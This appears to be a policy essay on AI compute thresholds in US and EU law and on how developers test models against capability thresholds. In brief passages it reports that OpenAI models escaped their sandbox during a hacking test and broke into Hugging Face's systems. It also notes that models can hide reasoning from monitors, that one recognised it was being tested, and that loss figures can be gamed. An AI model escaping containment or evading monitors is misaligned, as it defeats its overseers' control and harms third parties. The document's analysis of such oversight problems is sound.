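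California's SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires independent audits.

| Rule | Training compute | Other main condition | Status in December 2026 |
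|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Developer may contest the presumption | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Over 10²⁶ | Closed weights, stronger than the best open model | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
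| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

### How fast a fixed line fills

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could name only one or two models above it. By April 2025 there were about 30, and two models had passed 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the best-known forecast, starts from these figures and estimates how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

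They first projected how much compute the industry will use for training each year, rather than extending the count of models directly. They then assumed that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models in much the same way as in the past. This gave the number of new models of each size in each year, and they counted those above the threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation with many different values and reported the range that contained 90% of the results.

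"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" estimates that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. It also projects that each year will add more models than the year before.

As a simplified example, suppose that developers release 15 models a year whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run's, and another 15 in each factor of ten below that. Suppose also that the largest run starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year.

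| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁵ | New models above 10²⁶ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 46 | 31 | 15 |

The largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude each year, so about ten more new models exceed any fixed threshold than the year before. After four years, about 120 models are above 10²⁵ and about 60 are above 10²⁶. The total grows faster than linearly but much more slowly than compute, which is 125 times larger by then.

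Someone who assumed that models would keep arriving at the old pace would guess too low. About 30 models passed 10²⁵ between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2025, or a little more than one a month. Another 44 months at that pace would bring the total to 83 at the end of 2028, below Kumar and Manning's entire range. But this error is milder than those people make with compound interest, and a legislator who made it would still expect the law to cover many more models.

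The forecast's weakest assumption is probably that developers will divide their compute as before. If they put more into experiments or into running models for customers, they will train fewer large models than the forecast implies. As a rough check, the two thresholds are a factor of ten apart, which is 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. If training compute had grown at that rate for models of every size, about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ by September 2026. Epoch AI more cautiously projected about 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It noted that its counts will tend to be too low as a threshold falls further behind the largest models, because fewer of the models just above it will be notable or publicly documented.

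There is no reliable count of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of December 2026. Costa's August 2026 audit found no training-compute figure or estimate for any closed 2026 release in its sample, and those models are the most likely to exceed the threshold. State governments that use the threshold therefore can't tell from public sources how many models it covers.

Many models can cross a compute threshold without many companies being regulated, because one developer may train many of them. California and New York also limit the heavier duties to developers that meet a revenue condition. The European duties apply to each model, so the number of models matters more there.

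### A line that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under that definition, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find a steady number much easier to plan for.

A relative threshold works only if the regulator knows the size of the largest run. If that run used about 10²⁷ FLOP, as David Sacks's remark implied, a threshold of one-tenth would be 10²⁶. If the largest run has instead followed the fivefold trend from GPT-4, to about 8 × 10²⁷, the threshold would be 8 × 10²⁶. Many models could fall between those two values. If one developer secretly trained the largest model, the threshold would also rise for everyone else without their knowing.

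A more basic objection is that a relative threshold releases older, smaller models from the rules when somebody trains a larger one, although the older models are no less dangerous than before. That is acceptable if the purpose is to watch the few models whose abilities nobody has seen before, but it makes little sense if the purpose is to control every model that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to Epoch AI, regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, and which is better depends on what they are trying to prevent.

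### Notifying before the crossing

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the preamble, developers can know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold because they have to allocate compute before a large training run.

This makes developers forecast when they will cross the threshold, but the forecast is easy. Although compute grows exponentially from one generation of models to the next, it grows linearly within a single run on a fixed number of chips, so a developer only has to multiply the number of chips by their actual speed and the planned length of the run.

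The advance warning matters because a modern training run can reach the threshold quickly. A cluster of 25,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed performs 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 days. If the two-week notice period began only when a run reached the threshold, a developer could finish a run twice that size before the notice was due.

It is harder to know what else will count. The preamble includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. For example, a developer might plan 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training and expect to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. If it later adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, and its duty to notify the Commission starts when it decides to add that stage. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 ask developers to estimate the total before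 the main run begins, and accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%. At fivefold growth a year, a 30% error equals about two months of growth. Outsiders' estimates are far less accurate than that.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification.

California's definition also counts planned compute, so a company is a frontier developer once it has started training a model that it intends to train with more than 10²⁶ operations.

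### Who can change the number

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. When the department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, it kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

EU lawmakers plainly expected the threshold to go out of date. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

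The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* took a similar route. From 2027, it would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation, with the original figure remaining in place until the agency acted. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation automatically each year, to the nearest $100. It had no automatic adjustment for compute, even though compute grows several-fold a year while prices rise by a few percent.

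The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" to keep up with the technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. By September, amendments had removed that power, dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the attorney general's power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

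Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would be a large concession to an ordinary business, which would need 54 years to cover the difference at 3% annual growth. A company whose revenue grew 4.7-fold a year, as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, would cover it in about a year.

SB 53 retains only a yearly review, which is a long interval when training compute can grow fivefold between reviews. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions. Any change then requires the legislature to pass a bill. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's order. At the illustrative rate, training compute grows about 800-fold in that time.

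California may also come to rely less on its compute threshold. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, not only the largest (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations include independent testing during training and a power to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

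### Strong models below the line

The discussion so far concerns a threshold that is too low, but the American threshold may be too high. Evidence for this came in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

According to backslashN, a clarification on Twitter confirmed that his figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. California's definition also counts those stages, so applying it doesn't bring the models back above the threshold. In many cases the company had used considerably less than 10²⁶.

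"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so the law doesn't require one for a Claude model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

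Better algorithms are a large part of the reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put a wide range of AI tests on one scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls tenfold, for example from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a little over 15 months.

Nesov calculates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer could now train an equally strong model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the example illustrates how one year's methods can reduce the compute needed for a model of the same strength from well above a legal threshold to the threshold itself.

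Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes pacing AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. In response, Kaplan said that GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but that GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

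The difference between them is mostly reinforcement learning, which added little to the total compute. Anthropic's models used to take about six months to gain eight points on the index. At that pace, 15.5 points is nearly a year of progress, which would barely have shown up in a count of operations.

In the same figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. GPT-5 was reportedly trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold set between the two amounts would cover GPT-4.5 but miss GPT-5, the stronger model.

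Some people worry more about enforcement. International proposals to slow AI often rely on monitoring the large computing clusters used for training and leave smaller clusters unmonitored. Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* concluded that secret projects would be easier than these proposals assumed and that a pause on development would not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If they require several times 10²⁶, monitoring clusters of that size would still work for a while, though each improvement in algorithms would shorten that time.

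### Which way should the number move?

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a legal definition of frontier AI that changes with the technology. It isn't obvious which way the definition should change.

SB 53 came 23 months after Biden's order. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would have had to rise 22-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁷, to keep pace with the largest models. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would have had to fall 31-fold, to about 3 × 10²⁴, to keep covering models of the same ability.

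Those two answers are almost three orders of magnitude apart. 10²⁶ lies close to the middle, though there is no sign that anyone in Sacramento calculated it that way. A legislator who wants to regulate only the few most advanced models should raise the threshold, and one who wants to regulate every model as capable as a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP should lower it, because the current number achieves neither goal.

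### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as an initial filter, not as a precise measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a threshold to identify models that may be risky, then examine those models more closely with tests and risk assessments. It recommends that the results of this examination, not the compute, determine what safeguards a developer needs.

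Compute suits this role because developers know how much a model will use before it exists, while its abilities can only be tested later. Operations are also fairly easy to count, and large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Kaplan's disclosure shows that the filter misses more models than people thought, but it does not refute any of these arguments. The paper had already called for regulators to update their thresholds and add other measures.

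The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter fits the EU AI Act better than SB 53. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as test results and the number of users, and a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption, so mistakes in both directions have a remedy. SB 53 excludes every model below 10²⁶ operations, because the legislature removed smaller models from its scope, and it has no second filter to catch models that the threshold misses.

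Newsom made this kind of objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that regulating only the largest models could create "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The gap he described remains, though it matters less because SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did.

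KQED's story also shows that a law can miss an incident for reasons unrelated to its compute threshold. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this sort.

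Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. This deals with much of the problem Kaplan raised, because a company that spends that much on research remains covered when its models become cheaper to train. But AI revenue and research budgets are also growing exponentially, so more companies will cross these fixed thresholds over time.

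### Misjudgement or choice

Lawmakers seem to have expected growth when they set compute thresholds. Most of the record doesn't support explaining the whole history by exponential growth bias, which would mean they failed to foresee how soon their numbers would be out of date. The EU lawmakers named better algorithms in the text as a reason to change their threshold, and Biden's order and SB 1047 both provided for regular updates.

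Legislators also chose to remove the attorney general's power to update the threshold in SB 53. The July draft included that power, for the stated reason that technology changes, but they gave it up to win over opponents. A fixed threshold suited some of those opponents, who may have worried more about how a future attorney general would use the power than about compute growth. I don't think the decision required anyone to have misjudged how fast compute was growing.

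Bias is most plausible in the copying of 10²⁶. One state bill after another adopted the number from a federal order while the largest models grew many times over, and none of the sources records anyone working out again what it should be. Drafters may have anchored on a familiar figure, or they may have sensibly copied it on purpose because developers find one definition easier to follow than several, which is the reason Hochul gave. The text of the laws would be the same in either case, so it can't be used to determine which happened.

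The inflation clause in SB 1047 is a smaller clue. Drafters habitually adjust dollar amounts every year, but they have no comparable habit for a quantity that grows fivefold a year. They saw the problem, since they gave an agency the power to deal with it, but the adjustment they treated as routine was the one for inflation, which hardly mattered.

The clearest misjudgement in this record was by outside estimators, who typically overestimated Claude's training compute. Anyone who accepted their estimates would have believed that the 10²⁶ threshold was already too low to single out the leading models, and might have pressed California to raise it just as strong models were appearing below it.

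## How AI developers judge distance to capability thresholds

Companies that train AI models can test what the models do, so they don't have to rely on training compute as lawmakers do. The largest developers have published frameworks that use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said its safeguards must change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A developer needs to know when a model is approaching a threshold, so it has to decide how often to test and what to do when the results are unclear.

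### Test intervals and buffers

The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, was the first of these frameworks and called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also called for tests every three months, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold rise. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

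The length of these intervals depends on what is growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, this gives 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

| Rise in effective compute | Time if only algorithms improve (6-fold a year) | Time if compute grows too (30-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
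| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 9.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 12 months | 6.3 months |

Anthropic also placed its warning tests below the threshold. It aimed for a buffer of about sixfold, meaning that a model that just triggered the warning would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests, because a model could fall just short of the warning at one test and its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next. In that worst case, the model would be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold, which leaves about six weeks to prepare safeguards at 30-fold growth a year.

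If safeguards take six months to prepare, the buffer has to be much larger. Effective compute grows 5.5-fold in six months, so a developer that tests at every fourfold rise needs a warning test about 22-fold below the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy instead committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under that commitment, a buffer that was too small would delay the company but wouldn't leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

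Intervals in effective compute are also partly circular, because effective compute includes better algorithms, and a developer measures how much an algorithm has improved a model by testing the model. OpenAI's o1 models gained a great deal of ability from a training stage that added little to the operation count. A developer that counted only operations could have decided that no new test was due, a problem the three-month rule avoids.

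### What replaced the intervals

Later versions of the three frameworks rely less on numbers.

| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests at every fourfold rise and every three months | Risk reports every three to six months (2026) |
| OpenAI | Tests at every twofold rise | Tests before deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Tests at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Regular tests, and extra ones for models that may show an exceptional jump (2025) |

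By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July and has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports.

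At 30-fold growth a year, effective compute rises 2.3-fold in three months and 5.5-fold in six, so the risk reports come about as often as the old fourfold tests would have. What happens after a report has changed more. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi interprets the new version as a plan of action that the company can change at any time, and says the move from version 2.2 broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks the parts that matter most are the reports, the roadmap and the points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto a big advance in capabilities. The company has no firm commitment to pause while it catches up, so a buffer that is too small matters more.

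### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections against theft and misuse to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, but it couldn't clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, also without definitive evidence.

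Under a rule like this, a developer acts when the upper end of its estimate reaches the threshold, so it acts earlier when its tests are less precise. The resulting lead time depends on how imprecise the tests are, not on how long the safeguards take to prepare.

In November 2026 Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that a threshold had been met, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and under the lead-time formula a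 developer should declare a threshold met ahead of time.

The declaration may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If this was the threshold that Anthropic declared met in November, the declaration may have come almost four months after the models crossed it. At the 30-fold rate, effective compute triples in that time. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

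METR's plausible range for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so it is hard to say whether it has reached twofold. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought from reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". About six weeks before that report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### When the test runs out

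A test can also become too easy to measure the best models. According to Understanding AI, early models usually score near the minimum on a benchmark, then scores climb and finally bunch near the top. The practical maximum on the multiple-choice exam MMLU is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. AI companies have stopped reporting their scores on it.

METR's time horizons have a less obvious ceiling. When a model solves many of METR's longest tasks, METR has to extend its fitted curve past the data to estimate the model's horizon. It therefore reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least" 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. With horizons doubling every three and a half months, that range covers more than nine months of progress, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 13 months. Both periods are longer than the five months between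 tests under a fourfold interval.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold at a horizon of 40 hours. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, it was about four and a half months short of the threshold. But the top of METR's range was already above 40 hours, so a developer that acts when it can't rule out a crossing would have had to act at once. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" can show that a model has crossed a 10-hour threshold, but not that it is still below a 40-hour one.

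Anthropic has responded to the limits of its own tests by writing longer assessments. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, instead of relying only on threshold tests. These reports can include more kinds of evidence than the tests, but they depend more on their writers' judgement.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its results show how quickly a test can become too easy for models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its most difficult network without human help in every completed run. That network was hardened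 and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168.

The attacks were in some respects easier than real ones because the models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and got extra starting access through a setup error. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework.

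OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten the hardest network, so success there went from none of the runs to all of them within a few model releases. Scores on that network alone gave little warning. Scores on the small network did give warning, but less than eight months before the institute's December report. A policy that takes two years to put in place, such as a new law, couldn't have been finished in that time. Now that models win every run, success rates on the hardest network can't distinguish between them either, although the institute can still compare their costs.

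### Whether ability has a scale

Gregory Lewis, a critic of current measures of AI ability, argues that better tests wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has a scale for ability with equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but there is no reason to think that equal rises in benchmark scores are equal gains in ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

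Equal gains in a test score may not reflect equal gains in the skill the test is meant to measure, and equal gains in that skill may not produce equal gains in what people care about. Chess ratings avoid most of this problem because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games, but most work isn't like that. A model that beats another on 99.9% of programming problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

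The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful attempt. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped logistic curve. With α at 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. The step from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit and the step from 50% to 88% as two. Those units come from the choice of the logistic curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different units.

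The benchmarks also change with the models, because people design new ones to distinguish between current models. If each new benchmark were only slightly harder but better at distinguishing between similar models, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slowed.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which look like a more natural unit. But a horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks, so the steep curve of horizons and the straight line of the index may show the same progress on different scales. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

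The choice of scale affects how close a threshold looks. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, by 14 points a year. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months over that period, each doubling is worth about four points. Suppose a developer starts counting at a horizon of one hour, the threshold is 64 hours, and the best model is at 16. The model has covered about a quarter of the distance in hours but two-thirds of it in index points. On either scale it has two doublings left, which would take seven months if the trend holds.

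Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting a date. A developer can define a threshold by a task, such as breaking into a particular network, and forecast when a model will be able to do it. Changing the axis doesn't change that date if the forecaster redraws the same curve on the new axis. Drawing a straight line on each axis does give different dates, and nothing about ability itself determines which line to trust. Forecasters can only check which line has better predicted the performance of later models.

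The argument is a bigger problem for thresholds defined by speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch's index became 90% faster in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizons became 40% faster that October. A threshold set at double the earlier pace would have been nearly reached on the first measure but far from reached on the second. Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is also a doubling of the pace, so no one can say whether the company has crossed it without first choosing a measure and a baseline.

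### Pacing by pretraining loss

The proposal to pace AI development by pretraining loss came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in November 2026. The better a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, the lower its loss. An equivalent measure is perplexity. A loss of 0.99, about that of GPT-3.5, means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. (This assumes natural logarithms, which are standard.)

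Pachocki links past loss values to the abilities that appeared at them. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

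He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone could be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed a broader version, in which a company must show it is protected against the risks of the next tier of ability before moving up to it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

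Loss is useful because it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and because developers can measure it before the later stages of training have drawn out a model's abilities. By this measure the next window may be close. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another drop of the same size would bring the loss to about 0.70.

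Turning that into a date is hard. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, so the old rate implies a wait 4 to 10 times as long as the new one does. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki doesn't know where it is. Near the floor, smaller falls in loss would correspond to larger gains in ability. People can also link particular losses to particular abilities only in hindsight. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

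Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but he argued against a limit based on loss. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but allowed o3, a stronger model with a loss of 0.902. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5.

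Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones, and Lewis would say that the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 on that index has no fixed meaning. But Kaplan's example depends only on which model ranks higher. Loss also failed to reflect much of OpenAI's progress over a longer period. Zvi notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and it is one reason he also proposed limits based on other measures.

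Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, he lists changes to the end of a training run, or to the format of the test text, that would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look weak on an index of abilities would mean selling a worse product or lying.

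Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four models that went through the later stages of training at the same time scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest to the largest. Kaplan calls these results preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its better score. But he also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which hides it from monitors.

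His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds an index of finished models' ability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's stronger point is about comparing companies, and neither loss nor the index is ready for that. Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 only because it uses OpenAI's way of splitting text into tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Outsiders also see only released models, not the best ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model, which is about six months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

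### Slowing down before the threshold

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to security and safety work.

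Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei calls this wait an experiment. He wants a law that initially sets it at 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers and lets an agency extend it.

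Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers it a small step. His model suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous abilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress has about the same effect as 1.2 times the compute.

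The waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model because they apply to one AI model after another. These delays are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic only | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

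Lifland would like a longer wait and limits on the compute that companies spend on AI research. He disagrees with Amodei, who prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also thinks making the risks very small would take years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share filing of 26 October. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

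A waiting period doesn't require anyone to know how far away a threshold is. Under Anthropic's version, the company only has to know that a new model is better than the last, and Lewis's criticism doesn't apply to that kind of comparison. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to judge the size of the improvement. A developer that split one large improvement into ten small ones could argue that none of the ten was significant. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, so this loophole would make the delays shorter than those in his table.
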